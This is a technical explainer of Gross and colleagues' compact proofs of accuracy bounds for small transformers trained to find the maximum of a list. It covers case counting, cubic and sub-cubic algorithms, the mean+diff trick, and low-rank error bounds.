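Both the lemma and the argument about order fail if the score includes the position values p(i). Suppose a list has two positions with equal position parts, and the position values are 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Let x and y both have value 0, with raw weights 1 and 3. Two x's or two y's split the attention evenly and give a score of 0.5. With x first and y second, three quarters of the attention goes to the second position, so the score is 0.75, which is higher than the score of either pure list.

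Gross and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the position values separately. Since the softmax weights are non-negative and sum to one,

Σ wᵢ p(i) ≤ max p(i)

This is the warm-up theorem again, Theorem 6 in the paper. It was useless for token values because those differ by around 20. The position values are all small, however, and putting full weight on the worst one raises the limit by at most the difference between the largest and the smallest. Gross and colleagues note that they could have proved a finer version, in which the worst position has to fit the fixed tokens, but did not because the effect is so small.

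The logit difference now has an upper limit that a proof can compute from a few tokens. For a list with maximum m and last token q, and a wrong answer j, it is

Δ(j) ≤ EU[q, j] − EU[q, m] + (highest score of an adjacent pure sequence, in its worse order) + max p(i)

The direct path is exact. The middle term is also an attained maximum, because it is the score of a list that the model could actually be given. A proof loses accuracy here only by using one list's score in place of another's. But the last term assumes that the head gives all its attention to one position when computing position values and divides its attention normally when computing token values, which no input can make the model do.

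The property of adjacent pure sequences therefore needs a small correction for models with position values. The pure sequences have to pass a slightly stricter test than being answered correctly, with the worst position value added to their logit differences. Gross and colleagues allow for this in their main text by claiming only "a variant" of the simple property.

### Convex relaxation

The paper gives a general definition that covers this construction. It takes a group of real inputs and a larger set of relaxed inputs, and assigns each real input one or more relaxed ones. A function h gives each relaxed input a number. For every real input, at least one of its assigned relaxed inputs must have an h no higher than f, the model's performance on the real input. The definition also requires a small set of boundary cases and a theorem that if h is at least b on all of them, it is at least b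 on every relaxed input. Checking that h is at least b on the boundary cases therefore proves that f is at least b on the whole group.

For the Max-of-K models, each group contains all lists that share the same maximum, last token, number of changeable positions and set of allowed fillers. A relaxed input pairs a list with the position that supplies the position value. The function h is 1 if the resulting logit differences are all negative and 0 otherwise. The boundary cases are the pure sequences in their two orders, with the worst position for each wrong answer.

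Gross and colleagues call this a convex relaxation by analogy with convex optimisation, where a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Here, a small change means replacing one token or reordering the list. In the original problem, a search by such steps can stop at a list that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst of all, and they chose the relaxation so that this can't happen. Their theorems don't depend on any general result about convex functions.

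Gross and colleagues searched for the worst list by hand, in the general argument Q. Their arguments about fillers and order show that, for any weights, the worst case must be one of a few candidates. The computation C only has to evaluate those candidates with a particular model's weights and compare them, whereas an ordinary optimiser would repeat the search for each new model.

### Counting the cases

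Each case now consists of a maximum m, a last token q, a filler t′ and the number n of positions the filler occupies. A vocabulary of v tokens gives at most v³ choices for the three tokens, and n is less than the list length k, or zero if there is no filler. This reduces the vᵏ lists to O(v³k) cases, each with two orders to check.

The exact number is smaller, because neither the last token nor the filler can exceed the maximum. If q is smaller than m, the filler can occupy up to k − 2 positions, since one of the positions before the last must hold the maximum. If q equals m, the filler can occupy up to k − 1. Adding up the possibilities for 64 tokens gives the following numbers.

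| Length k | Possible lists | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,777,216 | 178,816 |
| 5 | 1,073,741,824 | 266,176 |
| 10 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 702,976 |
| 20 | about 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1,576,576 |

At length 4 there are about 94 times fewer cases than lists. The saving is much smaller than at length 20 because a short list has few positions to simplify. The list [5, 60, 12, 9] belongs to two cases. Both have maximum 60, last token 9 and two filler positions, but the filler is 5 in one and 12 in the other. If both pass, the proof can count the list as right. The same two checks also cover [12, 60, 5, 9], [60, 5, 12, 9] and every other arrangement of these tokens that ends in 9.

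A longer list adds only more possible values of n, so the number of cases grows in proportion to length. A larger vocabulary increases the number much faster. At length 10, going from 64 to 128 tokens raises it nearly eightfold, from 702,976 to about 5.6 million. Gross told Filan that for this network he always had to treat different maximum tokens as separate cases. The model receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so without looking at the weights, there is no way to infer its behaviour when the maximum is 61 from its behaviour when the maximum is 60. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require considering about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triples of tokens for a single head, even before counting how many positions each filler occupies.

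## Counting the correct sequences from shared tables

Each of the 178,816 cases at length 4 either passes or fails. The computation C turns these results into one number, the accuracy bound b, by counting the lists on which the passed cases prove the model right and dividing by the total number of lists. It can do this without going through the individual lists.

### From passing fillers to a count

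The program sorts each list into one group according to its maximum m, its last token q, and the number n of earlier positions holding a token below m. For example, [5, 60, 12, 9] belongs to the group with m = 60, q = 9 and n = 2. At length 4, the nearly 17 million lists fall into 6,304 groups.

For each group, the program tries every token below m as the filler of a pure sequence and counts how many pass. In outline, the algorithm that Gross and colleagues call the cubic proof is:

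```
count = 0
for each maximum m from 0 to 63:
    for each last token q from 0 to m:
        for each possible number n of filler positions:
            T = number of fillers below m that pass for this m, q and n
            count = count + (k−1 choose n) × Tⁿ
b = count / vᵏ
```

The formula in the second-to-last line is the number of lists in the group that contain only passing fillers. There are (k−1 choose n) ways to choose which n of the k − 1 positions before the last hold fillers, and the maximum goes into the others. Each filler can be any of the T passing tokens, which gives Tⁿ combinations. The model is right on all of these lists because all their adjacent pure sequences pass. They are called certified lists below.

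Multiplying T by itself is valid because each filler passes or fails on its own. If 12 and 31 both pass with two copies, then a list with one 12 and one 31 is also certified, without a separate test. A filler that passes with one copy can fail with two, so the program computes T separately for each n.

A group with n = 0 has only one list, for example [60, 60, 60, 9], and T is 1 if the list passes and 0 if it fails. A failure gives 0⁰, which most programming languages evaluate as 1, so the program would count a failed list as correct. The published pseudocode avoids this by defining 0⁰ as 0.

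### Checking one case

A case passes if the upper bound on its logit difference is negative for every wrong answer. Checking all 63 wrong answers in every case would multiply the running time by the vocabulary size v, making it quartic in v. Gross and colleagues avoid this by taking the worst case again, this time over the wrong answers.

For a given maximum m, let W(t) be the most that full attention to token t can favour any wrong answer, with the worst position value included:

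W(t) = max over j ≠ m of (EVOU[t, j] − EVOU[t, m] + max over i of (PVOU[i, j] − PVOU[i, m]))

Let D(q) be the most that the direct path can favour any wrong answer:

D(q) = max over j ≠ m of (EU[q, j] − EU[q, m])

A case with at least one filler then passes if

D(q) + Σ wᵢ W(tᵢ) < 0

in both orders of the pure sequence. The argument about pure sequences works for any set of token values, so it also works for W. Since W depends only on m and t, and D only on m and q, the program computes each of them once per pair of tokens and looks them up afterwards.

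This makes the check stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the maximum is 60, the filler is 12 and the last token is 9. Attention to the 12 mainly favours the answer 12, attention to the 9 mainly favours 9, and the direct path might favour 61. The check adds up all three effects, although no single wrong answer benefits from all of them. This matters little when the 60 gets nearly all the attention, but it can turn a narrow pass into a failure. For the groups without a filler, the program tries each wrong answer separately, because each pair of m and q has only one such case.

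### Why the running time is cubic

Each of the O(v³k) cases requires computing softmax weights for k positions, in two orders, and then summing k terms. The total is O(v³k²) operations (Theorem 12 in the paper).

The rest of the work must also fit within this total. Building the five tables takes on the order of v²d operations, which is less than v³ because the vectors have fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Computing all values of W and D takes on the order of v³ operations. The program also sorts the positions by how much attention they get, but only once for each last token. The exponent of v stays at 3 for lists of any length because no stored quantity depends on more than three tokens.

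One could remove a factor of k from this formula by storing sums of position parts in advance. In a pure sequence, all the maxima before the last position have the same token part A(m), so their total raw weight is A(m) times a sum of position parts. The same holds for the fillers. Each case would then take a fixed number of operations. The saving would be modest because most of the computation comes from the vocabulary size. v³ is 262,144, while k² is only 400 at length 20.

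### A worked count

Suppose a list of four tokens has maximum 50 and a smaller last token, say 20. At least one of the first three positions must hold the 50, so the number of fillers in those positions, n, can be 0, 1 or 2. There are 50 possible fillers, from 0 to 49. Suppose 48 of them pass and two fail, whatever the value of n.

| Filler positions n | All lists | Certified lists |
|---|---|---|
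| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 × 50 = 150 | 3 × 48 = 144 |
| 2 | 3 × 50² = 7,500 | 3 × 48² = 6,912 |
| Total | 7,651 | 7,057 |

The program adds 7,057 to its count, so it certifies about 92% of these lists. It checked 101 cases, one for n = 0 and 50 each for n = 1 and n = 2. If the last token were also 50, all three earlier positions could hold fillers, and with the same two failures the program would certify about 89%.

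Now suppose the list has 20 numbers, with the same maximum, the same last token and the same two failing fillers. There are about 8.7 × 10³¹ such lists, and the program certifies about 4.2 × 10³¹ of them, or 48%. The share of failing fillers is still 4%, but most of these lists have 18 filler positions, and the program doesn't certify a list if any of those positions holds a failing token. With two filler positions the certified share is 0.96², or 92%, and with 18 it is 0.96¹⁸, or 48%. To keep 92% at length 20, no more than about one filler in 200 could fail, so none of the 50 fillers could.

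In a trained model, the failing fillers are likely to be the tokens just below the maximum, and more of them fail as n grows. With the average values from the length-4 models, each step up in token value multiplies attention by 3.44, so one 50 gets more attention than two 49s but much less than 18 of them. One 50 gets 3.44² = 11.8 times as much attention as one 48, so it also gets less than 18 copies of 48, but it gets more than 18 copies of 47. If a length-20 model had these average values, the fillers 49 and 48 would therefore both fail at n = 18, although both would normally pass at length 4.

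The model can still get many of the uncertified lists right. For example, a list with a single 49 is uncertified only because 18 copies of 49 would fail.

### Comparison with dynamic programming

The cubic algorithm stores and reuses results, as dynamic programming does when it solves a large problem by solving each small subproblem once and reusing the answer. At length 20, for example, the check for maximum 60, last token 9 and 18 copies of the filler 12 is reused for every list in that group that contains at least one 12, about 5 × 10³² lists.

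Dynamic programming normally relies on optimal substructure, meaning that exact solutions to the parts of a problem combine into an exact solution to the whole. For instance, on the shortest route from A to C through B, the stretch from A to B is also a shortest route. Softmax lacks this property for the tokens of a list. A program that read the list from left to right would have to track the running numerator and denominator of the weighted average. Different beginnings would rarely give the same pair of sums, so the program could reuse almost nothing.

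The relaxation theorem fills this gap in only one direction, because the model can be right on a list even if one of the adjacent pure sequences fails. The cubic algorithm can therefore undercount the correct lists, whereas dynamic programming would count them exactly. Any undercount comes entirely from the tests that decide which fillers pass, since (k−1 choose n) × Tⁿ is the exact number of lists whose fillers all pass.

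### The bounds for trained models

Gross and colleagues published their results at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Besides the 151 models for lists of four, they trained 604 models on longer lists, some with a larger vocabulary. The ± figures below are again standard deviations across models.

| Length k | Vocabulary | Accuracy of the models | Cubic bound | FLOPs, cubic | FLOPs, brute force |
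|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 | 2²⁵ | 2⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 0.941 ± 0.011 | 2²⁶ | 2⁵⁴ |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 0.914 ± 0.021 | 2²⁸ | 2⁸⁶ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 0.882 ± 0.012 | 2³¹ | 2⁹⁶ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 0.884 ± 0.040 | 2²⁹ | 2¹⁴⁸ |

The accuracies for lengths above 4 are estimates from importance sampling. The FLOP counts come from running the code on placeholder arrays that record only their shapes and the operations performed on them. The team rounded these counts to powers of two.

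At length 4, the cubic proof uses about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy bound it proves is 4.6 percentage points lower. Running the model on individual lists with the same 2²⁵ operations would cover only 4,096 lists and prove a bound of 0.02%, even if each run took just vkd = 8,192 operations, a count that leaves out constant factors.

The bound of 0.9531 leaves about 787,000 lists uncertified, and the average model is wrong on only about 13,000 of these, or roughly 1 in 60. Every error must be among the uncertified lists, so running the model on just those lists and adding the correct ones to the count would give the exact accuracy with about a twentieth of the computation that brute force needs. At length 20 this is impossible, because the uncertified 12% is about 1.5 × 10³⁵ lists.

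The cubic proof takes under two minutes for the longer lists. The number of operations grows about as the formula predicts. Increasing the length from 4 to 20 multiplies it by 16, compared with 25 for k² alone, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by eight, which matches v³.

The bound falls with length, but far less than in the worked count. When the maximum is 62 and there are 18 filler positions, a single failing filler reduces the certified share to (61/62)¹⁸, or about 75%. An average bound of 88.4% at length 20 is therefore possible only if many groups have no failing filler. The models trained on lists of 20 must separate neighbouring numbers better than we would expect from the length-4 averages. The larger standard deviation at length 20 also fits the worked count, since one more failing filler lowers the certified share much more at that length than at length 4.

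The cubic proof achieves this with little knowledge of what the model has learned. Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it treats as arbitrary, a count they call the unexplained dimensionality. It is 2³⁰ for brute force at length 4, one number for each of the 64 output scores on each of the 64⁴ lists. It is about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, close to the 12,800 entries of the five tables. In the AXRP interview, Gross says this step needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. He adds that this token happens to be the maximum and that everything else counts as error.

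The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, has tried estimating the same models' accuracy without a guarantee. The method, described in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of assuming the worst case. The estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, but such estimates can be too high, and ARC considers them open to revision if someone points out structure in the network that they missed.

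### Other distributions of inputs

The bounds above treat every list as equally likely. For another distribution, only the line that adds to the count changes.

If the tokens of a list are independent and token t has probability p(t), the certified part of a group has probability

(k−1 choose n) × p(q) × p(m)ᵏ⁻¹⁻ⁿ × Pⁿ

where P is the total probability of the passing fillers. P takes the place of T, and with 64 equally likely tokens the formula gives the same bound as before. If the tokens depend on each other, one needs the probability that all the fillers in a list come from the passing set, and this may be harder to compute.

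The new bound can be much lower. In the worked count, the two failing fillers made up 4% of the possible fillers. If they made up 20% of the filler tokens that occur in practice, the certified share would fall from 92% to 64% for two filler positions, and from 48% to about 2% for 18. Gross and colleagues warn that the bound may be poor for distributions far from uniform, because too little of the proof's computation may then go to the inputs that matter most.

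The same records are useful when someone may be choosing inputs to make the model fail. The average over all lists then means little, because the attacker can pick an uncertified list every time. But if every filler in a group passes, and the list without fillers passes too, the model is right on every list in that group, whichever one the attacker picks.

### Exact and rounded arithmetic

The theorem behind the count doesn't account for rounding, but the team ran both the models and C in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Closing this gap requires proving that rounding changes the output of C by less than some number ε and the accuracy of the model by less than some number ε′. The accuracy of the model as run is then at least b − ε − ε′.

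Rounding matters only in close cases, because the program uses only the sign of each logit difference. A difference of −5 will stay negative, but one computed as −0.000001 may be positive in exact arithmetic, and at length 20 a single wrongly passed filler could add an enormous number of lists to the count. A simple safeguard would be to pass a case only if its logit difference is below a small negative threshold. If the threshold is further from zero than the combined rounding errors of C and the model, rounding cannot change C's result or the model's answer for any certified list, and b needs no correction.

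Someone would still have to prove how large the rounding errors can get by tracking them through the matrix products, the exponentials and the division in softmax. Gross and colleagues cite existing tools for this kind of analysis, including libraries for the Coq proof assistant.

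## Checking two tokens at a time instead of three

The cubic proof covers every combination of maximum token, last token and filler token, so the computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. This takes little computation with 64 tokens, but with 50,000, a proof that needs only pairs would be tens of thousands of times shorter.

Gross and colleagues call such proofs sub-cubic. To get one, the program must loop over fewer lists and also avoid doing 64 operations for each of the 4,096 pairs of tokens, because that is cubic as well. A sub-cubic proof saves computation by assuming the worst case more often than the cubic proof does, which lowers the accuracy bound.

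### Treating all distant tokens alike

The gap method uses a single test instead of testing each filler separately. The test depends on a whole number g, called the gap. For each group of lists with the same maximum m, last token q and number of filler positions, the program checks whether the model would be right if every token below the maximum did as much harm as any token from 0 to m − g could. If so, it counts as correct every list in the group whose smaller tokens are all at least g below the maximum. It counts every other list as wrong, even if the model gets it right.

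With a gap of 3 and a maximum of 60, for example, one test covers all fillers from 0 to 57. If it passes, it certifies [5, 60, 12, 9] but not [5, 60, 58, 9]. Lists of length 4 then need about 6,300 tests, one per group, instead of 178,816.

The test considers the worst attention and the worst effect on the output separately. Suppose that, when the last token is 9, the 57 gets more attention than any smaller token, while attention to a 3 can harm the output scores the most. The program then tests an imaginary token that gets as much attention as the 57 and does as much harm as the 3. This is pessimistic but takes little compute, because one pass through a row of EQKE gives the highest attention score among tokens 0 to t for every t, and a similar pass over the tokens gives the worst effect on the output.

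The program also stops treating the last token separately as a token that receives attention. That token either equals the maximum or is at least g below it, and in the second case the program replaces it with the imaginary token. Each relaxed list then contains only two kinds of token, which makes the order easy to handle. The average of their values depends only on how the attention is split between them, so the worst order puts the token with the worse value in the positions that get the most attention.

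A small gap can be enough because attention falls quickly with distance from the maximum. In the main model of Gross and colleagues, full attention to the maximum usually puts the right answer at least 7 ahead of every wrong one, while full attention to another token can typically put some wrong answer about 43 ahead. A token just below the maximum gets about a third of the maximum's attention, so its effect can be around 13, more than the 7. This effect falls to 1.1 for a token 3 below the maximum and to 0.3 for a token 4 below.

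### What a gap costs

Suppose the gap is g in every group and every test passes. If we subtract g − 1 from each copy of the maximum in every certified list, we get each list of numbers from 0 to 64 − g exactly once, ignoring a few lists of equal small numbers. The certified share is therefore ((65 − g)/64)ᵏ.

| Gap g | Certified share at length 4 | Certified share at length 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
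| 2 | 93.9% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 53.0% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 77.2% | 27.5% |

Long lists lose more because they are more likely to contain a token close to the maximum.

The gap can vary. The program reads it from a table with one entry for each combination of maximum, last token and number of smaller tokens. Gross and colleagues say that the naive search for good values takes longer than the brute-force proof, but should be easy to speed up. The search doesn't count towards the length of the proof, which only has to store the table and check it. Their theorem holds for any table of gaps, so a bad table can lower the bound but can't make it false.

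They also sketch how more pair tables could recover some of the lists with tokens close to the maximum, but have not implemented this.

### Separating the direct path from the attention head

After the fillers are grouped, only the wrong answers still require a cubic number of steps. For a maximum of 60 and a last token of 9, one would ideally add the direct path's effect to the attention head's effect for each of the 63 wrong answers and take the highest total. Doing this for every pair of maximum and last token takes on the order of 64³ steps.

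Gross and colleagues avoid this by decoupling the two effects. One way is to take the worst case over last tokens before adding anything. In one pass through EU, the program finds the highest and lowest scores that the direct path gives each output token across all last tokens. It uses the lowest score when that token is the correct answer and the highest otherwise. These scores don't depend on the last token, so the program can add them to the output-value term once for each pair of maximum and wrong answer, which takes only 64² steps.

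Their published algorithm instead keeps the last token and drops the answers. A group passes if

S(q) + P(m) + a·V(m) + (1 − a)·R < 0

Each term involves at most two tokens. Here a is the smallest share of attention that the copies of the maximum can get. V(m) is the strongest wrong answer's lead over m when all attention goes to the maximum, and it is normally negative. R is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of EVOU, across rows 0 to m − g. S(q) is the difference between the highest and lowest entries in row q of EU, and P(m) is the worst position value.

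As in the cubic proof, each term may come from a different wrong answer. Here, S(q) and R also don't depend on which answer is correct. EU gives larger answers slightly higher scores, so the lowest entry in a row probably belongs to a small number. When the maximum is 60, S(q) uses this lowest entry as if it were the direct path's score for 60.

### When splitting a minimum loses nothing

Taking worst cases separately can still give an exact answer. One example is finding the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f and g are tables. (Reversing all the signs turns a highest logit difference into a lowest value.) Once y is fixed, x affects only f and z affects only g. For each y, one can therefore find the lowest f and the lowest g separately and add them. The lowest of these sums is the exact answer, and finding it takes about 2 × 64² steps if each variable has 64 values.

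This works because the variables form a chain, with x tied to y and y tied to z. Adding a third table h(x, z) turns the chain into a triangle. Even after fixing y, one can't choose x and z separately, because h depends on both. Trying every pair of x and z for each y takes 64³ steps.

For example, let each variable be 0 or 1, and let each table be 1 if its two variables are equal and 0 if they differ. Each table's minimum is 0, so minimizing them separately gives a total of 0. The true minimum is 1, because at least two of the three variables must be equal when there are only two possible values. Without h, setting y to 0 and both x and z to 1 would give a total of 0, and the chain method would find this minimum.

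The tokens in a Max-of-K proof are even more interdependent. A pure sequence and a wrong answer involve four tokens: the last token q, the maximum m, the filler t and the wrong answer j. Each pair shares at least one table.

| Pair of tokens | Tables that depend on both |
|---|---|
| Last token and maximum | EQKE, EU |
| Last token and filler | EQKE |
| Last token and wrong answer | EU |
| Maximum and filler | EVOU |
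| Maximum and wrong answer | EVOU |
| Filler and wrong answer | EVOU |

The cubic proof assumes the worst case for the wrong answer, so it only loops over combinations of last token, maximum and filler. The gap method avoids checking each filler token individually. This leaves combinations of last token, maximum and wrong answer, which decoupling splits into pairs.

### The negative-triangle problem

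Computer scientists have studied a simple version of this difficulty, called the negative-triangle problem. A weighted graph is a set of points, some of them joined by edges, with a number on each edge. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains a triangle whose three numbers add up to less than zero. Asking whether f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z) can be negative is the same kind of question.

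Trying all triples of n points takes on the order of n³ steps. An algorithm is "truly subcubic" if its running time grows like n raised to a fixed power below 3, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of the largest number. Vassilevska Williams and Williams, in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, proved that the negative-triangle problem has such an algorithm if and only if one exists for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a graph. According to a seminar page from TIFR, an Indian research institute, nobody knows a subcubic algorithm for these problems or a proof that none exists.

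To count lists, a certificate must show, for each pair of maximum and last token, whether any third token makes that pair fail. This is more than showing whether any triangle is negative. *The Limits of Black-Box Reductions for All-Pairs Triangle Detection* (2026) calls the per-pair problem the "all-edge" variant and explains that it is subcubically equivalent to the original problem.

So a method that takes any three tables and returns the exact worst case over their triangle in nearly quadratic time would also solve all-pairs shortest paths faster than any known algorithm. We should not count on finding one, which is a good reason to accept a looser bound in exchange for a sub-cubic proof.

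But the equivalence doesn't show that exact proofs about transformers must be cubic. It applies to arbitrary tables, whereas a trained model's tables are products of matrices only 32 numbers wide, and one of them, EQKE, is almost entirely described by a single column and row. The model also multiplies attention weights by values, so its worst case is not simply a sum of three table entries. Finally, the equivalence is about how long it takes to compute an answer. A limit on that time wouldn't automatically limit proof length, because a proof can contain information that took much longer to find than to check, as the table of gaps does.

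### The mean+diff trick

Decoupling loses less if one first moves the predictable part of a table to where it can cancel against another table. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. Let F(y) be the average of f(x, y) over all x. Their Theorem 18 states that

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [F(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − F(y)]

where each minimum is over all the variables that appear inside its brackets. To prove it, write f as its average plus the deviation from that average. The minimum of a sum is never lower than the sum of the separate minima, which gives the right-hand side.

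As an extreme example, suppose y has two possible values, and k(y) is 10 for one and −10 for the other. Let f(x, y) = k(y) and g(y, z) = −k(y). The sum is always 0, so the true minimum is 0. Minimising f and g separately gives −10 − 10 = −20, because the two minima occur at different values of y. With the trick, F(y) = k(y), which cancels against g, and there are no deviations, so the result is 0.

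If f varies with x, the bound is too low by at most twice the largest deviation. It can then be worse than the bound from minimizing f and g separately. Suppose g is always 0, and f is always 0 except at one y, where it is 0 for half of the x values and 10 for the other half. Minimizing f and g separately gives the true minimum, 0. The average of f at that y is 5, so the lowest deviation is −5 and the trick gives a bound of −5.

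These examples are chains, so the exact method would solve them in about the same time. With k(y), fixing y gives 10 − 10 or −10 + 10, so the minimum is 0. A more general version of the theorem allows any function of y in place of the average. Using the minimum of f(x, y) over x makes the right-hand side exact, so the average can't improve on it if we only want the overall minimum of a chain.

The trick becomes useful when one needs a result for each pair of ends. Let x be the last token, y the wrong answer and z the maximum. The proof needs the minimum over y for every x and z separately, since it counts each group on its own. This is the distance product of two tables, which TIFR lists among the problems equivalent to all-pairs shortest paths. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, the minimum for a particular x and z is at least

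min over y of [F(y) + g(y, z)] + min over y of [f(x, y) − F(y)]

The first term depends only on z and the second only on x, so computing both for all tokens takes quadratic time. An average works well here because one unusual last token has little effect on it. If F used the worst last token instead, that token could spoil the results for the other 63.

In the Max-of-K proof, the program takes the share of attention that goes to the maximum and averages it over last tokens. Variants of the proof can average the direct path too. The program can then combine these averages with the output-value term for each wrong answer before choosing the worst wrong answer. Afterwards, it allows for how far each last token can deviate from the averages.

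Suppose the direct path adds 0.1 × j to the score of every answer j, whatever the last token is. Its entries in a row differ by up to 6.3, so S(q) is 6.3 for every maximum. But if the maximum is 60, the direct path adds at most 0.3 more to a wrong answer's score than to the correct answer's, and this happens when the wrong answer is 63. With the trick, the average is 0.1 × j and the deviations are zero, so the proof uses the correct amount for each answer.

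The real EU table is not this regular, but Gross and colleagues found that replacing each of its rows with the average row has little effect on the bound. They note that moving the average position vector into the token embeddings uses the same idea.

### The bounds for trained models

The accuracy bounds below come from Gross and colleagues and are again averages over the trained models. The mean+diff trick does not change the operation counts.

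| Length k | Vocabulary | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound with the trick | Sub-cubic bound without it | FLOPs, cubic | FLOPs, sub-cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.953 | 0.702 ± 0.033 | 0.349 ± 0.080 | 2²⁵ | 2²¹ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.941 | 0.705 ± 0.031 | 0.405 ± 0.073 | 2²⁶ | 2²² |
| 10 | 64 | 0.914 | 0.674 ± 0.028 | 0.539 ± 0.061 | 2²⁸ | 2²³ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.882 | 0.622 ± 0.031 | 0.390 ± 0.070 | 2³¹ | 2²⁴ |
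| 20 | 64 | 0.884 | 0.561 ± 0.043 | 0.486 ± 0.060 | 2²⁹ | 2²⁴ |

At length 4, the sub-cubic proof takes about a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, and the bound falls from 0.953 to 0.702. Without the mean+diff trick the bound would be 0.349, so the trick doubles it with almost no extra computation. The trick helps much less at length 20, where it raises the bound by 7.5 percentage points.

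If every test passed, a uniform gap of between 6 and 7 would give a bound of 0.702 at length 4. Without the trick, the equivalent gap is between 15 and 16. The models themselves are accurate at much smaller gaps. For the main model, Gross and colleagues looked at the smallest gap at which the model is right on every list the gap allows. This gap is typically between 1 and 5, and relying on these gaps leaves out only about 6.9% of lists. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the pessimistic test, which requires larger gaps than the model does, and not from giving up on lists with close tokens.

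At length 20, the bound is 56.1%. It could be at most 53% if every group needed a gap of 3, so many groups must pass with a gap of 1 or 2.

The main advantage of the sub-cubic proof is that its computation grows more slowly with vocabulary size. At length 10, doubling the vocabulary multiplies its operations by about two, compared with about eight for the cubic proof. Both figures are approximate because the operation counts are rounded.

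The running time of the sub-cubic proof is O(v²k² + v²d). The first term covers the softmax calculations for all the groups, and the second covers multiplying out the pair tables. At length 4 the second term is larger. Building the tables takes more than a million of the roughly two million operations, counting each multiplication and addition as one operation, so a much shorter proof would have to avoid computing the tables in full.

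## Low-rank tables and the growth of error bounds

Much of the computation in the sub-cubic proof goes into multiplying out the pair tables, and this step would be far larger for a language model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one pair table has about 2.5 billion entries. The smallest GPT-2 uses vectors of 768 numbers, so the last matrix product for a single table takes about 1.9 trillion multiplications. The embedding matrix used to compute the table has only 39 million entries.

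In the AXRP interview, Filan asked what is wrong with multiplying the matrices out, since it takes much less work than running every input. Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even in large networks. But it is only possible when nothing except matrix multiplication happens between the matrices. When there are non-linear steps in between, as in MLPs, a proof has to bound how small errors combine without multiplying the matrices out. The Max-of-K models are convenient for studying this problem because one can multiply everything out afterwards and compare the bound with the true error. Gross was aiming for a proof whose length is proportional to the number of weights, which he considers potentially the shortest one could hope for.

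### Replacing a table with a column and a row

EQKE is the product of E′, Q, Kᵀ and Ēᵀ. All the information in it passes through vectors of 32 numbers, so its singular value decomposition has at most 32 parts. Since the first part accounts for nearly all of the table in the trained models, one can write it as

EQKE[q, t] = s · c[q] · r[t] + error[q, t]

where c is a column of 64 numbers, r is a row of 64 numbers, and s is the singular value. This is a low-rank approximation, here of rank one, and it replaces 4,096 numbers with 129. A program can find c, r and s in O(vd²) time without computing the table. The proof stays valid even if they are not the best choice, because the error is by definition whatever is left over.

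By the usual standard of interpretability research, the error does nothing. Gross said in the interview that he thinks replacing the table with its rank-one part actually improves the model's performance. But a proof has to show that the error never does harm, on any list. Since softmax depends only on differences between scores, the quantity to bound is the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the error. If e is an upper bound on it, then for any last token q, maximum m and smaller token t,

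EQKE[q, m] − EQKE[q, t] ≥ s · c[q] · (r[m] − r[t]) − e

The proof then counts only the right-hand side as the maximum's lead. In the main model, entries of EQKE rise by about 6.9 for each step in token value, before the division by √32. An e of 6.9 therefore cancels the advantage of one step, so the proof requires a gap about one larger.

To keep e small, Gross and colleagues split E′ and Ē each into two rank-one parts and a remainder, and Q and K each into one rank-one part and a remainder. Multiplying out these sums gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Thirty-five contain a rank-one factor, so each is again a column times a row, and the program computes them exactly. The error left to bound is the product of the four remainders, whose entries look like random draws from a normal distribution.

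### The max row-diff inequality

Suppose we want to bound the differences within a row of a product AB without computing the product. The difference between columns i and j in row r is

(AB)[r, i] − (AB)[r, j] = Σ A[r, k] (B[k, i] − B[k, j])

where the sum runs over k. Let D(k) be the highest entry in row k of B minus the lowest. The difference in brackets lies between −D(k) and D(k), so each term is at most |A[r, k]| · D(k), and therefore

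(AB)[r, i] − (AB)[r, j] ≤ Σ |A[r, k]| · D(k)

The right-hand side does not depend on i or j. For a 64-by-32 matrix times a 32-by-64 matrix, computing the right-hand side for every row takes 2,048 multiplications and one pass through B, compared with 131,072 multiplications for the product.

For example, let the row of A be (2, −1), and let the rows of B be (1, 3, 2) and (4, 5, 1). The product is (−2, 1, 3), so the largest difference is 5. D is 2 for the first row of B and 4 for the second, which gives a bound of 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8. The bound is too high because no single pair of columns maximizes both terms. The first term is largest for column 2 minus column 1, and the second, which has a negative coefficient, is largest for column 3 minus column 2.

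The error in EQKE is a product of four matrices, so there are two ways to use the inequality. One is to multiply matrices together until only two are left and then apply it once, which takes O(vd²) operations. The other is to apply it repeatedly without multiplying any matrices together, which takes O(vd) operations and so meets Gross's target for this part of the proof.

### One error and six values for it

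Gross and colleagues multiplied out the main model's error to find its actual size. The largest difference within a row is about 1.85, roughly a quarter of a step in token value. They then tried to bound this difference with less and less computation.

One standard tool is the largest singular value of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 elsewhere gives the difference between entries i and j of every row. This vector has length √2, so no difference can exceed √2 times the largest singular value. For the multiplied-out error, that singular value is just under 7.6, so the bound is about 10.7.

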